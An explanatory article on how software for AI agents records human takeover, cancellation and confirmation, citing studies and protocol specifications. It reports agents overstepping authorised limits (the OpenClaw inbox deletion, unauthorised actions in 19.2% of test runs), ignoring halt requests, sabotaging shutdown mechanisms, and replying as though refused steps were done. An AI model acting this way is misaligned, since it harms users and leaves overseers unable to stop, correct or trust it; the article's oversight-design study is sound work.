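# Human takeover, cancellation and confirmation in software operated by AI agents

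## What are takeover, cancellation and confirmation, and why should software record them as states?

Takeover, cancellation and confirmation are ways a person can intervene while an AI agent operates software. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Agents now click, type, run commands and buy things in programs and websites built for people. In a takeover, a person takes control of the mouse, keyboard or browser session from the agent during a task. A cancellation is a signal that the work should stop and not resume. A confirmation is a pause before a particular action until a person approves or refuses it.

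Takeover, cancellation and confirmation each need a button or dialog box, which is easy to add. It is harder to design what the software records when someone presses the button and what it lets the agent do afterwards.

### The agent loop

The model acts on the computer only through the text it produces. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for one action such as a click or a command. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which someone asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix the failing tests in a file. Claude issues a tool call to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. Claude reads two files the same way, then issues calls to make an edit and rerun the tests. The tests pass, and the loop ends when Claude writes a closing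 message with no tool call for the harness to run.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Control returns to the user only when the model sends its closing message, and the model could request hundreds of tool calls before then. A user who wants to step in earlier has to interrupt the running loop.

The harness can interrupt the agent's loop between steps. Confirmation belongs after the model requests a tool call and before the harness runs it, when the harness can hold the call and prompt the person. After a result comes back, the harness can choose not to call the model again, so a cancellation that arrives then is easy to handle. A cancellation that arrives while an action is in flight (sent, but with no result yet) is much harder to handle. In a takeover, the person works directly in the browser or desktop that the agent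 was using, and the harness has to keep the loop paused while they do.

Takeover, cancellation and confirmation would not work if the model moved the mouse itself. *Computer Use*, an overview from the developer conference series AI Engineer, explains that application software captures the screen and applies the clicks. A click the model requests is only text until the software applies it.

### A flight booking

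For example, a traveller asks an agent to book a direct flight to Lisbon on a certain Friday for less than 300 euros. The agent searches the airline's website, picks a fare of 280 euros, fills in the passenger details and reaches the payment page.

Before the agent reaches the payment page, the site requires a password. The traveller would rather not give it to the agent, so she takes the mouse, logs in and returns control. This is a takeover followed by a handback. At the payment page, the harness holds the click on the "Pay" button, shows her the flight, the date and the price, and waits for a yes or a no. This step is a confirmation. If the trip is called off while the agent is still typing her name, she presses Stop to cancel the booking and expects not to receive a ticket later.

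Researchers draw similar distinctions. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the environment or of some steps. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, built a taxonomy from nine agents that grouped stopping and taking over together, separately from permission to proceed. They then watched 20 people use an "agent" that a researcher secretly operated, on tasks such as renting a holiday home or making a purchase, and found no new categories. All 20 worked at the same large technology company, so the study tests whether the categories are complete more than it shows how the general public uses agents.

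Software has to distinguish pausing from cancelling, because only a paused task may resume. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, does this with a state machine, which is a fixed list of states and the moves allowed between them. The operator can move a running session to PAUSED and back any number of times, but the code forbids any move out of STOPPED.

A correction changes what the agent is working towards, but the agent keeps control and the task continues, as when the traveller types "take the evening flight instead". Either the person or the agent can start a takeover. The collaborative tests in *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, include one mode where an expert takes control after seeing a serious error and another where the agent requests help through a special tool. In both, the agent continues from whatever the expert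 has left on the screen.

A crash ends the work without anyone deciding to end it. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes one status for a session that hits a temporary error and retries automatically, and another for an unrecoverable error. But when a session goes idle, the service reports the reason as "end_turn" whether the agent finished its turn or the user interrupted it, so a program that reads only that field cannot tell whether a flight booking was completed or abandoned.

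### A rule in the chat or a state in the harness

The traveller could try to require confirmation by typing "ask me before you pay". The sentence becomes part of the text the model reads at every step, and the model will probably comply. But nothing else in the system enforces it, so if the model requests the payment click anyway, the harness runs it like any other click.

Alternatively, the harness can enforce the rule by blocking a payment unless the task's record contains an approval for it. Anthropic describes permission rules in its coding agent, Claude Code, as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas instructions in the prompt only shape what the model attempts. When the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

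Codex uses both methods. Bolin describes a message at the start of the conversation that tells the model when to ask for permission, and a sandbox that limits which files and networks a command can reach. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. Written instructions also work only while the model can see them. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so a "don't pay yet" that exists only in the chat has no effect afterwards unless that list preserves it.

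Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how an agent's performance depends on the way it receives the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps. They gave agents a ten-step procurement project with a scripted user who requested steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again without wanting them repeated. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every step that was due exactly once, and nothing else. With only the conversation to go on, the open model Qwen3-235B, running without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38% of episodes. An accurate checklist at every turn raised this to 55%, a direct instruction such as "already done" to 84%, and a gate that refused forbidden steps to 98%. In one episode, the agent wrote that the checklist showed a step as done and then repeated the step.

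Better models close much of this gap. With reasoning on, the same model scored 80% from the conversation alone and 95% with the gate. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also with reasoning, got all 32 episodes right from the conversation alone once the instructions said that each step happens only once. So a strong model may well honour "ask me before you pay" nearly every time. However, 32 episodes with a cooperative, scripted user can't rule out a failure that happens once in a few hundred payments. With the gate, results stayed between 93% and 98% across models.

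Enforcement depends on the accuracy of the gate's record. When the researchers corrupted the record at a little under one error per episode, success dropped from 98% to 72%. On a benchmark where the right moment to act depended on interpreting free text, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 0.55 with a gate bound to the software's interpretation and 0.63 with the conversation alone. But on a benchmark built around an airline's customer-service policy, a gate raised the larger model's pass rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for the smaller model, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

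For the flight, this suggests trusting the gate to check whether the traveller has approved this payment, which is a plain fact that a harness can store. Whether a given click amounts to a payment is a judgement, and a gate that judges wrongly will consistently block or admit the wrong steps. The person also needs to see the refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that 70 of 86 steps that the gate refused for the smaller model came with a reply that read as though the work was done. A notice in the same turn, telling the model that the step had not gone through, reduced this to 0 of 89.

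### The states and the moves between them

A harness can keep the necessary record with few states. The flight booking needs eight, four of which are terminal, meaning a task cannot leave them.

| State | Who may act | What may change | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent, through the harness | Whatever the task's permissions cover | Any other state except cancelled |
| Awaiting confirmation | The person | Nothing; the proposed action stays frozen | Working (on a yes the harness runs that one action, on a no the agent looks for another way); human in control; cancellation requested; failed |
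| Human in control | The person | Whatever the person changes by hand | Working, after handback and a fresh look at the screen; cancellation requested; completed, if the person finishes the job; failed |
| Cancellation requested | The harness, to stop and tidy up | Only what in-flight actions still bring about | Cancelled; completed or failed, if the last action settled the matter first |
| Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | Nobody | Nothing; more work needs a new task | None |

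"Cancellation requested" covers the time between a request to cancel and confirmation of its outcome. If the traveller presses Stop while the charge is on its way to the airline, the harness has no confirmation yet of whether she has bought a ticket, so a record that reads "cancelled" might be false. Refusing the payment does not cancel the task, since the agent may go back and find a cheaper fare. "Rejected" describes a task that the agent or service declined to do at all.

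The harness also has to discard an approval that arrives after a stop. In *enclawed*, if the operator stops a session while an action is waiting for a decision, the waiting call ends with a "stopped" error because the approval no longer matters. In all other cases, the agent's code has to pass a checkpoint between actions, which raises an error if the session is stopped and waits if it is paused. Programmers call this cooperative cancellation, meaning that a stop request takes effect only when the receiving code checks for it and acts on it.

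A state also describes the task, not the world. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, calls the files, running processes and outside services that an agent touches "environment state". Marking a task "cancelled" in the harness's record doesn't change the airline's database.

### How Microsoft's UFO does it

*UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described Microsoft's UFO, an agent for Windows desktops. The component that operated a single application had four states, named CONTINUE, PENDING, FINISH and FAIL. PENDING was used for confirmation. When an action matched preset risk criteria, such as deleting important files, the agent paused until the user consented.

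Microsoft's *AppAgent State Machine*, the software's later documentation, expands the list to seven states and splits waiting into two. In PENDING, the agent asks a question, such as which of two "Export" buttons the user means, and resumes work after any answer. In CONFIRM, it has an action ready, and the user's answer decides whether that action happens. The split makes sense because software should not treat an answer like "the one on the left" as permission to delete something.

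The code is less reassuring than the diagram. The model itself triggers CONFIRM by writing that word in the status field of its reply, so an action it fails to recognise as dangerous goes ahead without the user being asked. If the safe_guard setting is turned off, the CONFIRM state approves the action automatically. When the user refuses, the component moves to FINISH, the state that also marks success, and records the subtask as FINISH. A traveller who refused the payment would therefore have a booking marked as finished. There is no state for a person in control or for a cancelled task.

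In the successor system, *UFO3* (2025), either the model's reasoning or fixed rules that react to errors, timeouts and outside events can change the state. A Stop button should trigger a fixed rule. If the model's text decided whether a cancellation took effect, the recorded state would be little more reliable than a sentence in the chat.

### Three races

A harness with the right states can still fail while switching between them. One cause is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events happens first. Human intervention makes these faults more likely because the person and the agent are working on the same task, and neither can predict exactly what the other will do next.

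A user may cancel an action as it is finishing. Suppose the traveller presses Stop just as the payment request leaves for the airline, and the connection then drops. Without a reply, the software can't tell whether the charge went through, and trying again might buy a second ticket. Feng and colleagues point out that designers must choose whether the agent aborts at once or finishes the current step, and that they may also need a way to roll back what it has just done.

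A person's input can interfere with the agent's. If the traveller clicks on the return date when the agent is about to type her surname, the surname lands in the date field. Running every command in order doesn't prevent this, because "select the field, then type" is two commands and her click can fall between them. AI Engineer describes the same problem with two controllers that share a browser session. UFO2 avoids it by giving the agent its own desktop window, with separate queues for mouse and keyboard events. The two can then work side by side, but a traveller who wants to type her password into the agent's half-finished form still has to enter the agent's window.

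The details of an action can change after a person sees them but before she approves it. For example, a dialog box might show a traveller a fare of 280 euros that has risen to 340 by the time she presses "Approve". Security engineers call this check-to-use gap TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". AI Engineer's overview recommends tying each approval to the account, action and amounts that the person saw, and treating it as void if any of them changes. The harness would then have to show the traveller the new price and ask again before buying the ticket.

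## Will an agent stop because it is told to?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent a rule much like "ask me before you pay", and the agent broke it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app, on a Mac mini. On a small test inbox, it had suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her answer. She then pointed it at her real inbox with the same rule, "don't action until I tell you to".

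The agent started deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced Yue's post and her screenshot of the chat on 23 February, describes commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

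### How the rule dropped out

Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Every email the agent lists takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. When the window fills, the harness compacts the conversation by shortening it, as Codex does. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards detail to save space.

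Yue's rule was one clause among thousands of words of email. If compaction kept the task (clear out old mail) but dropped the condition (wait for approval), the model no longer had an instruction to wait. This would also explain why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox, which was probably too small to trigger compaction.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from Yue. According to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an entry in a community archive of OpenClaw incidents, nobody has published the session logs and OpenClaw's developers have not published a post-mortem. The agent's account contradicts hers. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That reply is weak evidence, because Yue's question repeated the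 rule, and a model that had lost the rule could have produced the same sentence. If the reply was accurate, the case looks worse for written rules, because the model had the rule in view and deleted the mail anyway.

Afterwards the agent saved Yue's rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, but the file is only text that the model reads and doesn't block a delete command. Commenters also suggested a larger context window, which would only postpone compaction, and limits on the damage the agent could do. Limiting the damage is the strongest idea, because an agent needs only permission to read mail in order to suggest deletions. Without permission to delete, the agent could not have broken Yue's rule, whatever the compacted version left out.

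### A message in a queue and a signal to the harness

Yue's requests to stop failed for a different reason. They probably reached the agent as ordinary messages, which have to wait in a queue. Compaction had not removed them, because they were short and recent.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* documents how the current version handles a message that arrives while the agent is working. By default, any tool call already running finishes. If the model asked for several calls to run one after another, the harness skips those that haven't started. If it asked for them to run together, they all finish. The harness then adds the message to the conversation, and the model reads it before choosing its next action. Two other settings hold messages until the run ends. In Yue's case, that would have been after the last old email was gone.

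A single command can also do a lot of damage before it ends. A command that loops through an inbox and deletes every old message counts as one tool call, so a message that waits for the call to finish may arrive too late. Even when "Stop don't do anything" reaches the model, whether the agent stops still depends on how the model responds.

The harness handles a stop command without involving the model. It recognises the command, aborts the run and reports what happened. This still relies on cooperative cancellation, in which running code has to respond to the signal. According to OpenClaw, queuing a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped.

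Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue OpenClaw already had a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". The program's source code shows they were right. Before the change recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the harness treated any of six words, sent alone, as a stop command: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". If Yue's copy used the same list, none of her three messages would have matched, but "stop" on its own would have. Nobody has said which version she had installed.

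The developers then added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the harness ignore trailing punctuation such as exclamation marks. Version 2026.2.24 added "do not do that" and stop words in other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The Openclaw Newsletter covered the release on 25 February, two days after Yue's post.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 English stop phrases. But a phrase still has to be the whole message, so "stop, that's the wrong inbox" would presumably go to the model as ordinary text. Someone watching her email disappear won't check her wording against a list. A Stop button avoids the problem because a click has only one meaning. OpenClaw's control page has one, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

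Stopping the run may not stop everything it started, either. OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent to kill any commands it has left running in the background, so stopping them depends once more on the model.

### Asking a running agent to halt

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models ignore a request to stop, which a single incident can't show. The test used a harmless job in which an agent logged into a server, checked its health with commands of its own choice, then wrote a summary. It usually ran one command each for disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes. After the agent's first or second command, the researcher sent it a halt notice telling any AI agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

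In half of the halted runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it, and in the other half it appeared as a message in the conversation. In all 20 runs without a notice, the agents finished the check.

The agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, kept working after the halt notice in all 40 runs. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. Every agent that received the notice as a message mentioned it, but typically only after finishing the check and writing the summary, and sometimes with an apology. No agent mentioned the notice when it appeared in the command output.

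Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about agents in use now. Munirathinam also repeated the server test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and ran six models, of which only Claude Sonnet 5 dates from 2026, on a simulated task. In 120 of the 300 simulated runs, the harness itself checked for the notice and ended the loop when it appeared.

| Test | Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that stopped |
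|---|---|---|---|
| Server check | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 |
| Server check | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Message in the conversation | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, repeated | GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, repeated | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 |
| Simulated task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool result | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated task | Five others, including Claude Sonnet 5 | Tool result | 8 of 100 |
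| Simulated task, harness ends the loop | All six | Tool result | 120 of 120 |

Gemini stopped in most runs on the real server and every run on the simulated task, while the other five models each stopped at most 5 times in 20. So newer models don't necessarily stop more reliably, at least on this test.

The perfect score in the last row was almost certain, because the harness searched each tool result for a fixed line of text and ended the loop before the model's next turn. Munirathinam presents the figure as a check that the code works, and the harness never stopped a run by mistake in 60 runs without a halt. The row is useful mainly for comparison, since the models ran 195 actions after the halt when the harness left the decision to them and none when it enforced the halt.

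A model also has good reason to ignore an instruction to stop when it appears in a tool result. Anyone who controls a web page or a file can write commands in it, and attackers do this to hijack agents, a technique called prompt injection. Developers therefore train models to treat text from tools as information and to take instructions from the user. A line in a command's output telling the agent to stop looks a lot like a fairly mild attack. The low scores on the simulated task may partly reflect this training, and they don't measure what Claude Sonnet 5 would do if its user typed "stop".

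This defence doesn't cover the GPT-4o runs where the halt came as a message. But the jobs were short and read-only, and an agent that runs two more harmless commands and then reports the halt may be tidying up. Munirathinam concedes that the measure can't distinguish an agent that is winding down from one that is ignoring the halt. The difference hardly matters on a health check, but on an inbox two more commands could delete a year of mail.

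Other experiments found something closer to resistance. Munirathinam cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models mid-task that their environment would shut down before they could finish. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. One did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

### Changing the request halfway

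People interrupt agents to correct them more often than to stop them. Both kinds of interruption test whether a message that arrives mid-task changes what the agent does next.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built such a test from 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management pages. They wrote three kinds of interruption, none of which cancels the task. An addition supplies a detail missing from the first request, a revision corrects a mistake in it, and a retraction withdraws a detail. The researchers let an agent carry out the first request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the interruption 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. A run succeeded if the agent fulfilled the updated request.

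The test covered six models from 2025. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% within thirty and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%. The three models with downloadable weights did worse, with DeepSeek at 30%, Qwen at 26% and Mistral at 23%. Most of the improvement came in the first ten actions, and agents that hadn't adapted by then rarely did so later.

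Recoveries, the tasks that an agent failed with only the first request but completed once the addition arrived, show the effect of the message more directly. Opus recovered 70 of the 165 tasks, Sonnet 55, Haiku 52, DeepSeek 35, Qwen 32 and Mistral 27. The interruption rarely did harm, as each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the message.

Revisions mattered most, because an agent working from a mistaken request almost never reaches the right result. Opus's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions of a revision, while runs without the correction stayed near zero. Retractions affected the final score less and mainly helped agents finish sooner.

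When the missing information arrived in several messages, success generally rose with each one. Opus went from 21% after one interruption to 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% after the second to 20.6% after the third, a difference of one task. Each message supplied part of what the agent needed, so these figures don't show that interruption itself improves an agent's work.

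The scores also depend on both how well an agent adjusts to a correction and whether it can complete web tasks at all. The comparison runs received only the first request, so it is hard to tell how many failures came from the interruption and how many from a difficult website.

One example shows the first kind of failure. A user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added partway through that the trip started from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field, had the map recalculate and then answered. Similarly, the traveller who types "take the evening flight instead" could get a polite confirmation from her agent while the morning flight stays in the form. An agent's reply is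 therefore poor evidence that it has acted on a message, as it was with the GPT-4o agents that mentioned the halt and carried on.

### Staying within what the user allowed

Yue's rule was a limit she set in advance. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina tested how often agents cross such limits (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as email, travel, finance and software development.

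Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of one or more actions that go beyond the instruction. A run counts as out of authority if the agent performs any action on the list, regardless of whether it finishes the job or anyone is harmed. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix, so the run is both successful and out of authority.

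The researchers left the forbidden actions possible, so an agent asked only to look at files could still delete them. They did this to learn how models behave when the instruction is the only safeguard, as it was for Yue.

The experiment covered four models from 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) in three harnesses, with each model set to reason either briefly or at length. The agent acted outside its authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

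Across the 24 configurations, agents that completed more tasks were no more likely to stay within their limits. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but overstepped the most. Longer reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping (19.1% against 19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). When asked to find a sales target in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

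The 19.2% rate should be higher than in everyday use, because Zhang, Li and colleagues built the tasks from situations that had already led agents to overstep. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is therefore too strong. However, they counted only the actions on each list, so they missed any other overstepping. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the test can't show what happens when an agent works long enough to trigger compaction. Another model judged the runs, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100.

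Agents exceeded their authority less often when they consulted the simulated user before finishing. They consulted the user in 31.8% of runs and exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, amount of reasoning and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may be more inclined to ask on tasks where the limits are obvious. But the simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, so asking at least gave the agent a chance to be told not to take it. The 14.0% of runs in which agents asked and still overstepped are a reason not to leave the decision to ask to the model, since an agent can ask about one step and then take another without permission.

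### Models that do comply

Models often follow a request to stay away, especially before they start. In another experiment, Munirathinam had a server display a notice at login that banned AI agents. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs where it saw a milder notice, either a warning or a request to slow down. So the agents were responding to the notice's content, not just its presence.

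Munirathinam explains the contrast by saying that an agent at the login screen has invested nothing yet, while an agent in the middle of a task is driven to finish it. This fits GPT-4o-mini, which always withdrew at login and never stopped mid-task, but not Gemini, which stopped more often in the middle of the server check than it withdrew at the start. The differences between models are larger than any general effect of timing.

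A model's response to a notice can also depend on whether someone else has authorised the work. In a smaller test, when the prompt stated that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five despite the notice. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. Neither response is plainly wrong, because the owner may well have given permission, but false claims of permission are a common trick.

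AI companies could train models to stop more reliably, and at least one has included this in its plans. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for the models it builds itself. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. A model that could finish a task only by breaking a rule in the code would have to fail the task, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports. The second requirement is more relevant here because the GPT-4o agents didn't fight a shutdown. They finished what they were doing, and Yue's agent kept working until she killed it.

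The draft can't have changed any model's behaviour yet, because Microsoft planned to train models on a revised version, due before the end of 2026 after six weeks of public consultation. Under the draft, Microsoft's models would put an operator's policies ahead of a user's preferences, so a company that deploys one could presumably set rules that a user's request doesn't override. Microsoft says the code will shape "the technical controls, the operational and monitoring systems" around its models as well as their training. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes the announcement.

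## What does a cancel request promise?

Suppose the traveller has a Stop button that signals the harness directly, which Yue didn't have on her phone. When she presses it, the harness gets the message, but whether the work ends depends on where it is running, and it may be running in several places at once. The model may be writing its next step while a command runs on her computer, a second agent compares fares and the airline's server processes a payment.

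### One press of Stop, layer by layer

The model's text is the easiest part to stop. The harness can close its connection to the model or discard whatever still arrives, which wastes only some computation. If the model was halfway through writing a tool call, that call never runs.

A tool call that is already running is harder to cancel. If the call is a program that the harness started on the traveller's own computer, the harness can have the operating system end it. On Linux and macOS, a "terminate" signal lets the program save its work and delete temporary files before it exits, but the program's code can also ignore the signal. This is called cooperative cancellation. Forced termination uses a "kill" signal, which ends the program at once and can't be blocked by any code.

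Cooperative cancellation depends on when the receiving program checks for a stop request. A program that renames a thousand photos can check after each one, so it halts almost immediately and leaves every photo either renamed or untouched. If it checks only at the end, it renames them all anyway. Some programs can't check at all while they are busy. Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to coding agents, makes cancellation optional partly because a program that can do only one thing at a time can't easily react to a cancel message.

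Forced termination works on those programs too, but it can stop a program in the middle of a step. It may leave a half-written file or a locked database, and the program never reports how far it got. For Yue the risk was worth taking, since each message was either deleted or not and she was losing more mail every second. Forced termination helps much less with a payment. Killing the program that sent the payment request does not recall the request, and the program can no longer receive the answer.

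Many systems ask first and use force after a deadline. In a2akit, an open-source toolkit for agent servers, the worker (the program doing the job) has to notice a cancellation signal. If it hasn't cooperated within 60 seconds, the default limit, the server itself changes the task's record to "canceled". This changes only the record, so a worker stuck in a long call could still be running.

A command can launch a background process and return at once, so the harness treats the tool call as finished while the process keeps running. To stop that process without relying on the model, the harness needs its own list of everything it has launched.

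Sub-agents, agents that the main agent gives part of the job, run their own loops and may start commands of their own. A harness that runs all the loops can stop all of them if its code passes the signal down. The Agent Client Protocol's cancellation rules, which became stable on 29 June 2026, cover this case (*Request Cancellation is stabilized*, 2026). A program that supports them must cancel the request and everything nested inside it. It must then answer the original request, either with a valid response such as partial results or with an error code that means "cancelled". The sender can wait for that answer before it reports that the work has stopped. Programs also use this error code for cancellations that start internally, for example when the model reaches its context limit, so the code alone doesn't show that a person pressed Stop.

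The harness can't directly stop work on the airline's server from the traveller's computer. It can only send a cancel request, and the protocol between them determines what the server must do in response.

### MCP, where a closed connection is a cancel request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a harness, acting as the client, use tools that run in separate programs called servers. An airline could offer its booking system as an MCP tool, and the agent could then book without clicking through the website. The current version dates from 28 July 2026.

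How a client cancels a request depends on the type of connection. Over the web, the server can answer each request on a separate stream, and under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) the client cancels a request by closing that request's stream. A server that runs as a local program has no separate stream for each request, so the client sends a notification with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason.

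When a server receives a cancellation notification, it should stop the work and free the resources it was using. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* allows the server to ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished the work, or cannot cancel that kind of request. Because of network delay, a cancellation may also arrive after the work is done, or even after the server has sent its reply. Both sides have to handle this without breaking, and the client should ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled.

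These rules suit a web search, because nobody needs the results of a search they have cancelled, but they don't suit a payment. Once the traveller's harness closes the stream, the server must not send anything more about that request, so if it charged her card a moment earlier, it can't report the charge on that stream. The harness would have to find out through a new request, for example by calling a tool that lists her bookings.

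The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), had nearly the opposite rule for dropped connections. Because connections can fail at any time, a server was not supposed to treat a disconnection as a cancellation, and a client was supposed to send an explicit notice to cancel. Servers could also let a client resume a broken stream. The July version dropped resumption and made every disconnection a cancellation, on the grounds that a closed stream is unambiguous when each request has its own.

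A closed stream identifies which request to cancel, but not why the stream closed. If the traveller's train enters a tunnel, the airline's server receives the same signal as if she had pressed Stop. A slow server can also lead to that signal, because a client should cancel any request that exceeds its time limit. According to the Model Context Protocol list of changes, if the connection broke by accident, a client that still needs the result has to send the request again under a new ID. Resending a payment request could buy a second ticket unless both requests carry a label that lets the airline recognise a repeat.

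The new rule does have a safety advantage, because work that loses contact with its client now tends to stop instead of continuing with nobody watching. That is probably the better default for a long search or a bulk edit.

### Tasks that may finish anyway

For slow work, MCP has an extension called tasks. The server replies immediately with a task ID, and the client checks the status from time to time. Losing the connection matters much less, since the client can reconnect and use the same ID. A task's status can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled, and the last three are final.

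To cancel a task, the client sends a request with the task's ID, and the server must acknowledge it with an empty reply. However, the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. After the acknowledgement, the status may still be "working", and the task may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

An earlier, experimental design promised more. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), a server that received a valid cancel request had to set the task to "cancelled" before it replied, and the task had to keep that status even if the work finished. A user would like that rule better, since the screen changes as soon as she presses the button. But if the airline issued the ticket a second later, the record would still read "cancelled" for good. The Model Context Protocol proposal that replaced the design describes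 the request as "a signal, not a state query" and explains that a separate worker often determines whether and when to stop, so the server can't report the outcome when the request arrives.

The replacement makes the status more truthful, but a harness has to take more care to learn the truth:

- A client may delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends the cancel request, and it need not ask for the status again. A harness that does this with a payment may never learn that the traveller owns a ticket.
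- "Completed" includes tool calls that returned an error. A declined card could therefore end as a completed task, and the harness has to read the result as well as the status.
- A server may mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed, and may then delete it. So "failed" doesn't prove that the airline took no money.

The redesign also removed a useful setting from the 2025 version, which a server used to declare in advance whether it supported cancelling tasks. In the extension, a server that ignores every cancel request sends the same empty acknowledgement as one that obeys them all.

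### Agents that answer to someone else

The traveller's agent might hand the whole booking to an agent run by a travel company. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for that kind of delegation. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The traveller's agent, as the client, sees only a description of the other agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through. It cannot see the other agent's tools or plans, so it cannot directly stop one of them.

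An A2A task has nine possible states. Four are terminal: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Two are interruptions, for when the agent needs more input or someone has to log in. "Submitted" and "working" are the active states. The ninth, "unspecified", exists because the data format needs a zero value. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "rejected" as the agent deciding, at the outset or partway through, not to perform the task.

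None of the nine statuses means "someone has asked to cancel this and the outcome is still open", and MCP's tasks have no such status either. So the traveller's own harness has to record the "cancellation requested" state that the flight booking needs.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancel request attempts the cancellation and returns the updated task. The attempt may fail because the task has already ended or has reached a stage at which the agent can't cancel it. If the task has already ended, the server returns a TaskNotCancelableError. This error is more informative than MCP's empty acknowledgement, but it is the same whether the task completed, failed or was already canceled, so the harness still has to fetch the task to learn whether there is a ticket.

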